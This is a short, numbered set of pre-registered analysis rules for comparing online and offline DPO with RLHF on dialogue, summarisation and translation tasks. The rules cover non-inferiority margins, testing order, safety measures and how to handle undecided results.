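1. RLHF must beat SFT first. On dialogue and summarisation, the lower end of its interval against SFT must lie above 55%, and on translation its lead must exceed 3 ESA points. Otherwise the task can't show whether another method matches RLHF.
2. Online DPO is tested against RLHF before the offline arm. The second test counts only if the first succeeds, and this fixed order makes a correction for two tests unnecessary.
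3. An arm is no worse on a task if its interval stays above the margin. If the interval crosses the margin, the result is undecided. If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, the arm is worse.
4. Each measure in the last row of the table has its own margin, such as 3 points for safe answers. An arm that has clearly lost more than that fails the task, whatever its win rate, and an unclear result on such a measure leaves the task undecided.
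5. If people and the model judge disagree about the winner, the human result stands, and the team reads 100 of the disputed answers to find out why.
6. The claim that a method matches RLHF in general requires success on all three tasks. With two successes and one undecided result, the team names the two tasks and leaves the third open. With two successes and one loss, it reports that the answer depends on the task, and does not average the three.
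7. More seeds can settle an undecided result only if the plan set their number in advance and made the test stricter to allow for a second look. Adding runs until the interval fits would eventually produce a match by chance.
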